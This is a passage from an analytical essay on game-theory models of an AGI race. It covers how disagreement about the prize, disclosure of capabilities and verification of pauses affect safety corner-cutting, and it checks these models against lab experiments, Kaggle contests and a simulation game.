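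If danger grows faster than corner-cutting, moderate disagreement can be slightly more dangerous than none, though extreme disagreement can still be safer. Skipping one of ten safety tests may do little harm, while skipping all ten could be disastrous. Suppose the danger is proportional to the square of the winner's corner-cutting. If the rivals' estimates of the prize move from 100 and 100 to about 133 and 67, the danger rises by about 5%, because the believer's corner-cutting increases from 25 to almost 30. At 160 and 40, the danger is about 15% lower than with equal estimates.

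### When both sides suffer the disaster

So far, each player's corner-cutting has harmed only that player. In the race to AGI, the main worry is a disaster that harms everyone. Suppose, as Armstrong and colleagues do, that only the winner's system can cause one, and that each unit of the winner's corner-cutting costs both sides 1. If North's corner-cutting is $x$ and South's is $y$, North's payoff becomes

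$$\frac{V_1x-x^2-y^2}{x+y}$$

and South's is the same with $V_2y$ in place of $V_1x$. Solving for the equilibrium gives:

| Prizes (North, South) | North's corner-cutting | South's | Winner's, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 160, 40 | 55.4 | 36.0 | 47.7 |
| 400, 100 | 138.5 | 90.0 | 119.4 |

All the levels of corner-cutting are higher than before, because a player that loses no longer suffers the consequences of its own recklessness. Spreading the beliefs out still lowers the winner's corner-cutting slightly, and raising one belief still increases it a great deal.

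South's response to a keener rival, however, is now the opposite. When North's prize rises from 100 to 400, South's corner-cutting rises from 50 to 90, whereas under private costs it fell from 25 to 16. South still thinks the prize is worth only 100, but it cuts more corners because North has become so reckless that letting it win is more dangerous. The same reasoning is behind Tan's "saviour premium". Stafford and colleagues describe a similar motive for deploying early, to end the race before the other side causes a disaster.

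The same pattern appears when the two teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have different enmities. With $\mu$ at 1 and both enmities at 0.8, the chance of disaster is 37.5%. With enmities of 1 and 0.6, which have the same average, it falls to 33.6%. But with both enmities at 0.6, the chance is 16.7%, so raising one team's enmity to 1 about doubles it. The team that stays at 0.6 lowers its safety level from 0.83 to 0.71 in response.

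A government that loses the race can also still finish its own system, a possibility that Roussel and colleagues list among the limitations of their model. If corner-cutting on either side harms both sides whoever wins, each side still loses 1 for every unit of its own corner-cutting, plus an extra amount from its rival's that it can't control. Both then choose the levels in the private-cost table, and the relevant measure of danger is the total, which disagreement reduces from 50 to 32. This is the most favourable case for disagreement, but it assumes that the loser releases its system as hastily as it would have if it had won. A loser with no reason left to hurry could take the time to make its system safe.

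### Four worlds with only two policies

These contests let players adjust their safety by small amounts. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments instead choose between policies. In their model, each of two states can race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which carries none. If both pause, one of them still wins safely, so a "pause" is not a permanent ban.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe costs both states $C$, measured relative to a safe win. In their main example, the winner takes everything ($W=1$) and small differences in capability matter a lot. The formulas in their appendix then give two thresholds for equally capable states. A state pauses if its rival pauses once $C$ exceeds about 1.6, and pauses even if its rival races once $C$ exceeds about 8.9. Roussel and colleagues distinguish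 four "worlds":

| World | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, $C$ below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | Equal states, $C$ from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, $C$ above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Leader with an 88% chance of winning, $C$ from about 1.4 to 3.6 |

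Subversion happens because the leader expects to win even if it is careful, while the laggard has little chance unless it races. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states drop to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty lowers them too. The uncertainty parameter measures how much luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it. The result is therefore closer to the finding that less decisive races are safer.

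A similar sequence appears when states can change speed at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's two main strategies are racing and "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up. They find that, of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the disaster risk is low, both are equilibria at intermediate risk, and only pacing is one at high risk. In their *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome depends in a comparable way on how much the firms trust their rivals to be rational. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to ruin.

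Roussel and colleagues give both states the same $C$. They conjecture that different beliefs about it, and what each side can find out about the other's belief, would affect whether a moratorium is rational. They don't test this or say in which direction the effect would go. Applying their thresholds to each government's own estimate gives a partial answer, for equal states that know each other's beliefs:

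| North's $C$ | South's $C$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Both pause or both race |
| 3 | 1 | Both race |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | Both pause or both race |
| 9 | 2 | Both pause |
| 10 | 1 | North pauses and South races |

With an average estimate of 2, disagreement can rule out a moratorium, because a government at 1 races whatever happens and its rival at 3 follows. With an average of 5.5, disagreement can guarantee a moratorium, because North, at 9, is frightened enough to pause whatever South does, and South, at 2, is willing to pause as long as North does. If each estimate moves one more point from the average, to 10 and 1, South races whatever North does. The size of the disagreement matters less than whether the less frightened government is above the lower threshold.

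Disagreement can rule out mutual restraint in the RAND model, because both countries bear the whole danger if either accelerates. In the earlier example, North put the value of accelerating at 12 and South at 4, and both raced. If both had put it at the average, 8, mutual restraint would have been possible. The Tullock result that disagreement lowers corner-cutting therefore doesn't carry over to choices between two policies. If one government's valuation crosses the threshold for accelerating, the other may accelerate too, even when the average valuation is below that threshold.

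### A larger prize and a larger disaster

People who believe the prize is larger probably also believe a disaster would be worse. Someone who expects AI to remain a useful office tool thinks both are small, while someone who expects superintelligence may think both are enormous. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty fanciful. He argued that governments convinced enough to take the dangers seriously would also see that world predominance was at stake.

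In a one-shot game, however, increasing the prize and the disaster in the same proportion does not change how rivals behave. In the RAND model, the threshold for accelerating is $1-d/c$, where $d$ is the value of accelerating and $c$ is the danger, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Enmity and Roussel and colleagues' $C$ are also ratios. In their analysis of the windfall clause, Bova and colleagues make the general point that multiplying the winner's and loser's payoffs by the same factor does not affect how firms behave.

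Linked beliefs can therefore make a large disagreement irrelevant to safety. Suppose North thinks the prize is 200 and each unit of corner-cutting costs it 2, while South thinks the figures are 100 and 1. In the Tullock contest with private costs, each chooses 25 units of corner-cutting, as they would if they agreed on either pair of figures. North would still outspend South on anything with a fixed price, such as chips, because its beliefs don't affect that price. So North's larger budget wouldn't mean that it was cutting more corners.

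Aschenbrenner's conclusion holds only if the perceived prize grows faster than the perceived danger. Suppose a safe win is worth 120, a safe loss 20 and a disaster −80, which makes enmity 0.5. If a government raises its estimate of a safe win to 220 and changes nothing else, enmity rises to 0.67. If both teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model make that change, with $\mu$ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 25%. If the perceived danger grew faster than the perceived prize, enmity would fall, and taking AGI seriously would make a treaty easier.

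When a model includes time, increasing the prize and the danger by the same proportion can change whether a rival races. In the earlier example with timelines, South held back because racing alone was worth only 4 and meant giving up 9 in ordinary income. If South came to think that the prize and the danger were both three times as large, racing alone would be worth 12 while the ordinary income stayed at 9, so South would race. If South had instead put the danger above the value of accelerating, tripling both would have given it more reason to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, proportional growth doesn't have this effect, because a disaster destroys the same profits that the firms are competing for, and a firm that expects twice the profits has twice as much to lose.

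The link between the two beliefs also affects how to read evidence of growing alarm. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. But $C$ is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning, and they hold the other parameters fixed. Governments may have raised their estimates of what winning is worth over the same period, so we can't tell from letters and polls about the danger alone whether $C$ has gone up.

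## What sharing information does to safety

North could tell South how good its best AI system is, how much it thinks winning is worth, or whether it has slowed down. These disclosures affect corner-cutting in different ways, and some can make a race more dangerous.

### How capable each side is

In the previous section, the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model chose their safety levels without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The results below are for two teams, with enmity $e$ and capabilities between 0 and $\mu$ as before.

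A team that knows only its own capability $x$ chooses a safety level of $x/(1+e)$, capped at 1 (full safety), where $e$ is the level of enmity. With an enmity of 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses only 0.11. The weaker team expects to lose, so its low safety will seldom matter.

When capabilities are public, only the gap between the teams matters. Call the gap $\Delta$ and the leader's safety level $s$. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level below $s-\Delta$, so winning would be worth at most $s-\Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The leader is therefore secure up to the point where the two are equal:

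$$s-\Delta=(1-e)s \qquad\text{or}\qquad s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

With an enmity of 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead gives up three quarters of its safety. One that is at least 0.8 ahead gives up none. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster at that enmity:

| Importance of capability ($\mu$) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
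| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 12% | 24% |

In the bottom two rows, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. Disaster under private knowledge happens mainly when the winner is weak, which requires both teams to be weak, whereas under public knowledge it happens when the teams are close in strength. As $\mu$ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls as $1/\mu^2$, while the chance that they are close falls only as $1/\mu$.

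Total ignorance is the safest case in every row, but it's hard to turn into a policy. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. A laboratory that constantly tests its models against its competitors' is hardly that ignorant.

### When luck matters

In that model, the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the rest of the model but let luck play a part, and they find that public knowledge is the more dangerous kind only in highly decisive races. If $k_i$ is a state's capability minus its safety level, its chance of winning is

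$$\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i)+\exp(mk_j)}$$

where $m$ is decisiveness. In an otherwise even race, giving up a tenth of its safety raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 52% if $m$ is 1, and to 65% if $m$ is 6.

Making capabilities public can increase or reduce safety. If states learn that they are far apart, the laggard stops taking risks and the leader can be more careful, but states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically to get ahead. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9 and a $\mu$ of 1.44, disclosure increases safety when decisiveness is below about 6 and reduces it when decisiveness is higher.

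Luck makes more difference when capabilities are public because the leader then cuts safety until the two sides perform almost equally well. A little extra performance improves the odds of winning most when the race is that close, so a fall in decisiveness quickly removes the reason to cut safety. When capabilities are secret, the winner is usually well ahead without knowing it, so a fall in decisiveness changes behaviour slowly, and reckless laggards win more often.

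High decisiveness alone doesn't make openness harmful. At the settings of that simulation, the formulas for a perfectly decisive race give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public. The large penalty for openness in the table above appears only when capability also counts for much more than risk-taking.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast its remaining work accurately, and it had become much more secretive. On this account, states should be open about their capabilities early in a race and more guarded towards the end.

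It's hard to say which stage AI has reached. The 2023 version of the paper warns that unfounded hype about language models could push states into needless risks, and cites experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Many forecasts have since moved much earlier, so the example is no longer convincing. The warning still applies, because a government that believes a small lead will decide the race has a reason to cut corners on safety even if that belief is wrong.

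The paper illustrates its two effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet production. The United States hurried to catch up. When it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness would have slowed the missile race, but the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 gave the United States a reason to speed up. It showed that the two countries were close, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, began to do so.

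The missile case fits the model loosely because Khrushchev was bluffing, while states in the model are uncertain about each other but not deceived. It is therefore better evidence for disclosure that a rival can check than for disclosure in general.

### What each side believes about the prize

When North, the believer, shares its evidence with South, the sceptic, the effect on safety depends on where their estimates of the prize end up. The table uses the two contests from the previous section, with North initially valuing the prize at 160 and South at 40. It shows the winner's average corner-cutting, first when each side's corner-cutting harms only itself and then when the winner's corner-cutting harms both sides. These figures are illustrations, not published results.

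| Result of sharing | Prizes (North, South) | Harm to oneself | Harm to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No convergence | 160, 40 | 21.8 | 47.7 |
| South comes up to North's estimate | 160, 160 | 40 | 80 |
| They meet in the middle | 100, 100 | 25 | 50 |
| North comes down to South's estimate | 40, 40 | 10 | 20 |

Persuading the sceptic makes the race much more dangerous, while persuading the believer makes it much safer. A compromise between their views is slightly worse than continued disagreement in these contests. But in the RAND example a compromise made mutual restraint possible, so it may still be worthwhile when governments have only two policies to choose from.

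Players who share a prior can't choose which way their beliefs converge, because that depends on the evidence. In the example from the second section, each government secretly assesses whether AGI is near or far, and each assessment is right 80% of the time. The next table shows how much the winner cuts corners on average, assuming that corner-cutting harms only the side that does it and that each government allows for what the other might have found.

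| What the assessments found | Kept secret | Exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Both "near" | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| One "near", one "far" | 16.1 | 15.5 |
| Both "far" | 11.4 | 9.9 |

Weighted by how often each row occurs, both columns average about 15.5. Exchanging results makes the most dangerous case more dangerous and the safest case safer. If danger grew with the square of corner-cutting, exchanging results would slightly increase the average danger.

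One-sided disclosure has larger effects. Suppose North found "near" and South found "far". If only North reveals its result, the winner's average rises from 16.1 to 17.5, because South raises its estimate and North has no reason to lower its own. If only South reveals its result, the average falls to 13.6. A government that publishes its most exciting evidence while its rival withholds disappointing results therefore makes the race more dangerous than it would be under secrecy or a full exchange.

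If the disagreement comes from different priors, South learns nothing about the prize from North's estimate, but it does learn what North believes. Suppose South had wrongly assumed that North was also a sceptic who valued the prize at 40, and North knew this. When corner-cutting harms only the side that does it, correcting South's mistake lowers the winner's average corner-cutting from 25 to 21.8, because South sees that it is outmatched and cuts fewer corners. When the winner's corner-cutting harms both sides, the correction raises the average from 35.9 to 47.7, because South takes more risks to keep a reckless rival from winning. The second case is more worrying for AGI, because it means a frank exchange between governments that can't persuade each other could do harm.

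Evidence about the danger is less risky to share than evidence about the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that greater average damage from a disaster never lowers safety and that greater enmity never raises it, whatever the states know about each other's capabilities. In practice, though, the two kinds of evidence are hard to separate, because a demonstration that an AI system could cripple a power grid also gives states a reason to want one.

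### Whether each side has stopped

In the contests above, each side chooses its safety level once, so information about a rival can change only that choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information has another use when rivals can make agreements, because each can make its behaviour depend on the other's. To do that, a government needs to know whether its rival has slowed down.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies how sharing information affects safety. It begins with the World Economic Forum of January 2026, where Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

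In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can occur at a known hazard rate. Once both have stopped, the disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

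If each firm immediately sees the other stop, no race goes beyond a certain point. Suppose the firms are level and one stops. The other gains by advancing only as long as its profits grow at a faster rate than the hazard. Once they no longer do, either firm can safely stop, because its rival will see this and want to stop too. So neither firm goes past that point.

For example, suppose a firm's profits grow at 50% a year while it advances and shrink at 25% a year while its rival advances. The hazard rate starts at 10% a year and grows at 40% a year. The race ends when the hazard rate reaches 50%, after about four years. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would stop after about 2.3 years, when the hazard rate reaches 25%, which is how fast their profits grow when both advance. Perfect visibility therefore limits the race, but the two firms still race for longer than is best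 for them.

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and it is still exposed to the disaster. If news is slow enough, in one equilibrium neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though in others both stop. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm wants the other to stop first. The resulting war of attrition pushes the race past the old limit, but by less as detection gets faster.

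In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, the hazard rate is 100% a year, if one unit of time in the model is a year. Endless racing is then an equilibrium only if the average detection delay exceeds 15 years. So when the danger is that great and each firm is sure the other is rational, slow detection does little to keep them from stopping.

### How much trust restraint needs

Doubt about the rival is a bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. A rational firm could behave the same way if it thought the prize was enormous or the danger negligible. The results may therefore also apply when rivals disagree, although the paper doesn't model that case.

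Firms can coordinate by agreeing to stop together on a known date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Stopping together takes less trust in this example, as long as detection is slow, and this creates three zones. The table shows these zones for an average detection delay of four years. The figures for a 100% hazard use the paper's parameters, and those for 60% apply the paper's formulas to a less dangerous technology.

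| Hazard of 100% a year | Hazard of 60% a year | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Trust below 7% | Trust below 34% | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| Trust of 7% to 30% | Trust of 34% to 63% | Both firms may stop at once, or neither may ever stop |
| Trust above 30% | Trust above 63% | Stopping first pays if the rival is otherwise likely to race on |

"Trust" here is the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational. Firms need less trust when the danger is greater, because continuing to race is worth so little that even a small chance that the rival will respond justifies stopping. In the top zone, two rational firms could still race forever, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises. If the odds that the rival is rational are twice those at the threshold, the chance of racing forever is at most one in four.

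Faster detection encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will respond sooner. But it undermines an agreement to stop together. Because checking is easier, each firm is more tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

Moderately good verification can be worse than poor verification. With the paper's parameters and trust of about 8%, an agreement to stop together holds while the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years. If better verification makes the delay shorter than that, the agreement collapses and every equilibrium is an endless race. Restraint returns when the average delay falls below about seven months, because a firm is then willing to stop first.

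This can happen, but only within a narrow range of trust. In the paper's example, trust must be between about 7% and 12%. At a hazard of 60%, the range is about 34% to 42%. Above those ranges, better detection moves the firms directly from the middle zone to the top one.

The results also depend on the assumption that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if a firm could restart, the limit on the race would no longer apply. Threats to resume could keep firms racing past that limit, but they could also lead them to stop earlier, at a point that is better for both.

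### Slowing down while capabilities stay hidden

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that firms can restart a paused programme, as governments and companies usually can. Firms in the model face no danger as long as they match their pace to that of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. The paper was prompted by Amodei's call in September 2026 for companies to slow AI development in this way, which other American AI leaders soon supported.

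The previous section described how the equilibrium changes from racing to pacing as the danger rises. The cutoffs depend on profits and on the speed of safety research. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it advances at full speed, $\beta$ the rate at which they shrink when its rival does, and $g$ the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. The main result concerns a measure of the hazard that firms would face by racing:

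| Hazard from racing | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

The lower cutoff comes from the payoff a firm can guarantee itself by racing. If it races alone, it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. So if a joint race is worth more than joint pacing, no promise to pace will hold. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because a period without danger is worth more than the lead it gives up.

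With an $\alpha$ of 50% a year, a $\beta$ of 30% and a $g$ of one half, the cutoffs are hazards of 10% and 25% a year. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 4% and 10%. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

Pacing requires the leader to give up its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a firm that is behind races until it catches up while the leader holds back, and the firms then advance together. If the leader is already too far ahead of safety research, it prefers to keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to the danger for too long. A country whose AI policy aims only to keep its lead would find this restraint hard to accept.

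All of this assumes that each firm can see the other's capabilities. The paper also covers the case where a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a lag $L$. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead if the rival races too.

At low hazards, no agreement to pace works anyway, and at high hazards pacing survives any lag. In between, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 25% a year and a constant hazard whenever capabilities are ahead of safety research, the published formula gives these limits:

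| Hazard per year | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 12% | 0.9 years |
| 15% | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 5.9 years |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. This would shorten the lag but wouldn't guarantee restraint, because joint racing is an equilibrium whatever the lag.

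This advice is in some tension with the finding that rivals who learn they are close may cut corners. An evaluator could reduce the tension by reporting only whether a firm has kept to the agreed pace, which is enough to trigger a response to cheating but reveals less about what the firm's unreleased models can do. If the agreement collapsed, however, the rivals would know from their record of compliance that they were close, and public knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous when rivals are close.

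In the model, both firms agree about the hazard. If they disagreed, the less worried firm would determine how good the monitoring had to be. Suppose one firm puts the hazard at 20% a year and the other at 12%. The first would keep to the agreement even with a lag of almost six years, but the second would break it if the lag were longer than about eleven months. If the second firm put the hazard at 8%, it would race even if its rival could see everything it did, and only evidence that changed its mind about the danger would help.

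## Checking the predictions against experiments and industry data

The models predict that rivals work hardest when they are level, that a rival who falls far behind gives up, and that visible progress encourages some rivals and discourages others. Economists have tested these predictions with laboratory experiments, industry records and online contests, with mixed results. There is much less evidence on whether a sceptic follows a believer into a race.

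### Contests with unequal prizes

In a typical contest experiment, each subject gets some money, chooses how much of it to spend on trying to win a prize, and keeps the rest. An experimenter can imitate a believer and a sceptic by offering one subject 200 for winning and the other 100. This tests the spending equations but not the effect of disagreement, because both subjects are right about what they would get.

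Subjects usually spend more than the equilibrium amount in Tullock contests and in all-pay auctions with more than two players, though less consistently in auctions with two. A popular explanation is that people enjoy winning for its own sake, which could make a sceptic's cut in spending harder to see. In theory, a sceptic with a prize of 100 cuts its spending from 25 to 22.2, or 11%, when its rival's prize rises from 100 to 200. If winning is itself worth another 50 to each player, the sceptic's spending falls from 37.5 to 35.2, or only 6%. National prestige could have the same effect on governments.

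Spending also varies more between subjects than the theory predicts, which makes such a small cut hard to detect. If the standard deviation of spending were 20, an experimenter would need more than 800 sceptics facing each kind of rival to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 25 to 22.2 at the 5% significance level. A Tullock experiment that finds no withdrawal is therefore weak evidence against the prediction. In the two-player all-pay auction, where the predicted fall is from 50 to 25, about 24 sceptics for each kind of rival would be enough if subjects randomised as the theory predicts.

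### Who works hardest in a laboratory race

*Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) reports an experiment in which subjects competed in races with several prizes and no fixed end. Subjects invested most when they were close to their rivals, and in most versions of the experiment one side tended to gain an entrenched lead. An earlier version of the paper, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), reports that concerns about rivalry explain little of the extra investment in close races. A model in which players choose better options more often, but not always, can account for this extra investment.

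In their theory, small changes to the set-up determine whether competition lasts or one side takes a permanent lead. The subjects' behaviour changed far less than the theory predicts. That is a reason to doubt some of the more detailed predictions of the spending models, such as those that depend on when a player pays for its research.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports a similar ranking from races in which subjects had complete information. Average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Subjects who started behind won less often, but that would happen even if their position had no effect on their effort. Players invested more after a round in which knowledge spilled over. If that carries over to AI, a leader that publishes its methods makes it easier for others to catch up and may also encourage them to spend more.

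Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested Harris and Vickers's model and found less support for the theory. Tied subjects invested more near the end of the race, but subjects in general tended to invest more as they progressed, for reasons he could not explain. The size of the gap between rivals mostly did not affect investment as predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

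There is fairly good laboratory evidence that effort peaks when rivals are level, though not all experiments find this. The laboratory evidence that followers give up is weaker, and the field evidence is also mixed.

### Followers in industry

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk drive firms behind the technological leader innovated more, which fits Reinganum's work. A leader gains less from a better drive if that drive replaces some sales of its existing one. The pattern was weaker where there were many entrants or where firms made drives for their own use, and Lerner suggests that strategic interaction may matter less in those cases. These exceptions support the view that rivalry, and not just the ease of copying, made followers innovate.

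Disk drive makers, however, were competing for a series of prizes, so a firm that missed one generation could still win the next. The finding contradicts a general rule that laggards give up, but it doesn't show what laggards would do if they expected the first winner to keep its lead permanently.

Company accounts are often too coarse to test these models. A firm could be racing on one drug while cutting back on another, and its total budget would not show either. Cockburn and Henderson, in *Racing to Invest?*, complained that few data were detailed enough to test the theory, and obtained internal information on individual research programmes at ten major drug companies. National AI budgets are too coarse for the same reason, since they combine spending on many programmes.

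### What a leaderboard does

Kaggle is an online platform where contestants compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset, and a public leaderboard shows how well everyone is doing. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied 57 Kaggle contests with prizes from $1,000 to $500,000 and an average of 894 teams each.

Teams were more likely to quit when they fell behind. When a team's score was one standard deviation further below the best score, its chance of making no more submissions was about 2.8 percentage points higher. This is a large effect, since only about 6% of all submissions were a team's last. But among teams that scored in the top quarter of their contest, falling behind made almost no difference.

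Lemus and Marshall also looked at what happened just after somebody clearly beat the previous best score. The table gives approximate changes in the number of submissions.

| Teams | Change after a new best score |
|---|---|
| All teams | −2% |
| Finished outside the top 50 | −5% |
| Finished in the top 50 | +1% |
| Finished outside the top 10 | −4% |
| Finished in the top 10 | +5% |

The change is statistically distinguishable from zero for the top ten teams but not for the top 50. Strong teams seem to respond to a rival's success by working harder, while weaker ones become discouraged. However, the table sorts teams by where they finished, and some may have reached the top ten because they kept working after a rival's breakthrough, which would exaggerate the difference.

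The encouragement effect from the learning models could also explain the top teams' reaction, but these data can't separate it from ordinary competition. Lemus and Marshall leave learning out of their model.

In simulations of a model fitted to the contests, adding a leaderboard increased submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average, although it lowered the best score in about a fifth of the contests. The leaderboard increased activity more in contests where strong players' scores varied a lot. The lead changes hands more often in such contests, so being behind is less discouraging.

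They then ran an experiment with 220 students in 44 ten-day contests. Each contest had five invited players and offered a $50 gift card for the most accurate predictions. Half the contests, chosen at random, had a leaderboard. These received an average of about 39 submissions, against about 8 in the others, and their best scores were higher. But players in the contests without a leaderboard got no feedback at all, so part of the gap may come from players learning how well they were doing themselves, rather than how well their rivals were doing.

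The Kaggle results do not establish that players overspent. Lemus and Marshall estimate that the total cost of all submissions exceeded the prize in most of the 57 contests, but they calculate this by multiplying the number of submissions by the average cost across all opportunities to submit. That average includes opportunities that players turned down because the cost was too high, so players must have spent less than the estimate.

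Overall, the contests support the prediction that visible progress can have opposite effects on different players. They are a poor guide to how often rivals would quit in a race between two governments, because a weak team among nearly 900 gives up only a tiny chance of winning by leaving.

### Do sceptics follow believers?

None of these studies gives rivals different beliefs about the same prize, and experiments that do are hard to find. Kaggle, for example, announces its prizes to everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, even if it isn't racing now, but this restates the prediction and isn't evidence for it. Szkup and Trevino's coordination experiments come closer, but they don't involve a race.

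A laboratory experiment could test the prediction fairly cheaply. Suppose an experimenter pays a prize of 100 only if an obscure historical claim is true. Each subject first states how likely the claim is, and the experimenter then pairs a subject who said 80% with one who said 30% in a Tullock contest. If each assumes that the other shares their view, the first spends 20 and the second spends 7.5. The experimenter could then tell half of the pairs what both partners had said.

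If the subjects disagree because they have different priors, both should spend less after learning each other's estimates, with the believer spending about 16 and the sceptic about 6. If each treats the other's estimate as evidence, their estimates should move closer together. If both settled on 55%, each would spend 13.75, which is much more than the sceptic spent before. Asking for their probabilities again would show directly whether the sceptic had changed its mind. A similar experiment with the two-choice race could test whether sceptics accelerate only because they expect believers to.

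### Role-playing the AI race

Simulation games include governments, secrecy and the risk of disaster, which laboratory races usually leave out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, two for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. Each turn, teams chose policies and research projects without seeing the others' choices, and they could keep some of their own secret. A facilitator decided what happened next, sometimes with dice.

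When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI in the same final turn. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it internally until near the end. In almost all sessions, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy its system the option of delaying for safety, but no team ever took it. In the few sessions where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

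These results fit the prediction that close rivals cut corners, but the way the game ends may exaggerate them. In the repeated RAND model, rivals show restraint because they fear retaliation. Players who know that a session is nearly over have little reason to fear it.

In quite a few sessions, the side in second place attacked the leader, often through a cyber operation, to stop it from finishing, rather than giving up or simply working harder. The spending models leave out this option, which helps a laggard much more than a leader. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of knocking a rival out of the race. It would raise a laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 37%, but a leader's only from 90% to 93%. The laggard's gain is worth 27 to a believer who values the prize at 100, and about 11 to a sceptic who values it at 40. If retaliation would cause a loss of 15, only the believer would attack.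 These figures are invented, but they suggest that a believer who falls behind could be more dangerous than any of the spending models imply.

The game provides much less evidence on whether sceptics follow believers. Its designers set the victory conditions, so they partly decided what winning was worth. The rules that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe give teams different roles and resources, but not different estimates of the prize or of when somebody will win it. Most sessions included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risks.

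The players' behaviour is also questionable evidence about China. Players on the Chinese government and company teams usually coordinated without being told to, while American companies more often acted without their government's knowledge. But 21 of the sessions took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China (eight were fully remote), so the players' behaviour may mostly reflect how Westerners imagine the Chinese government works.

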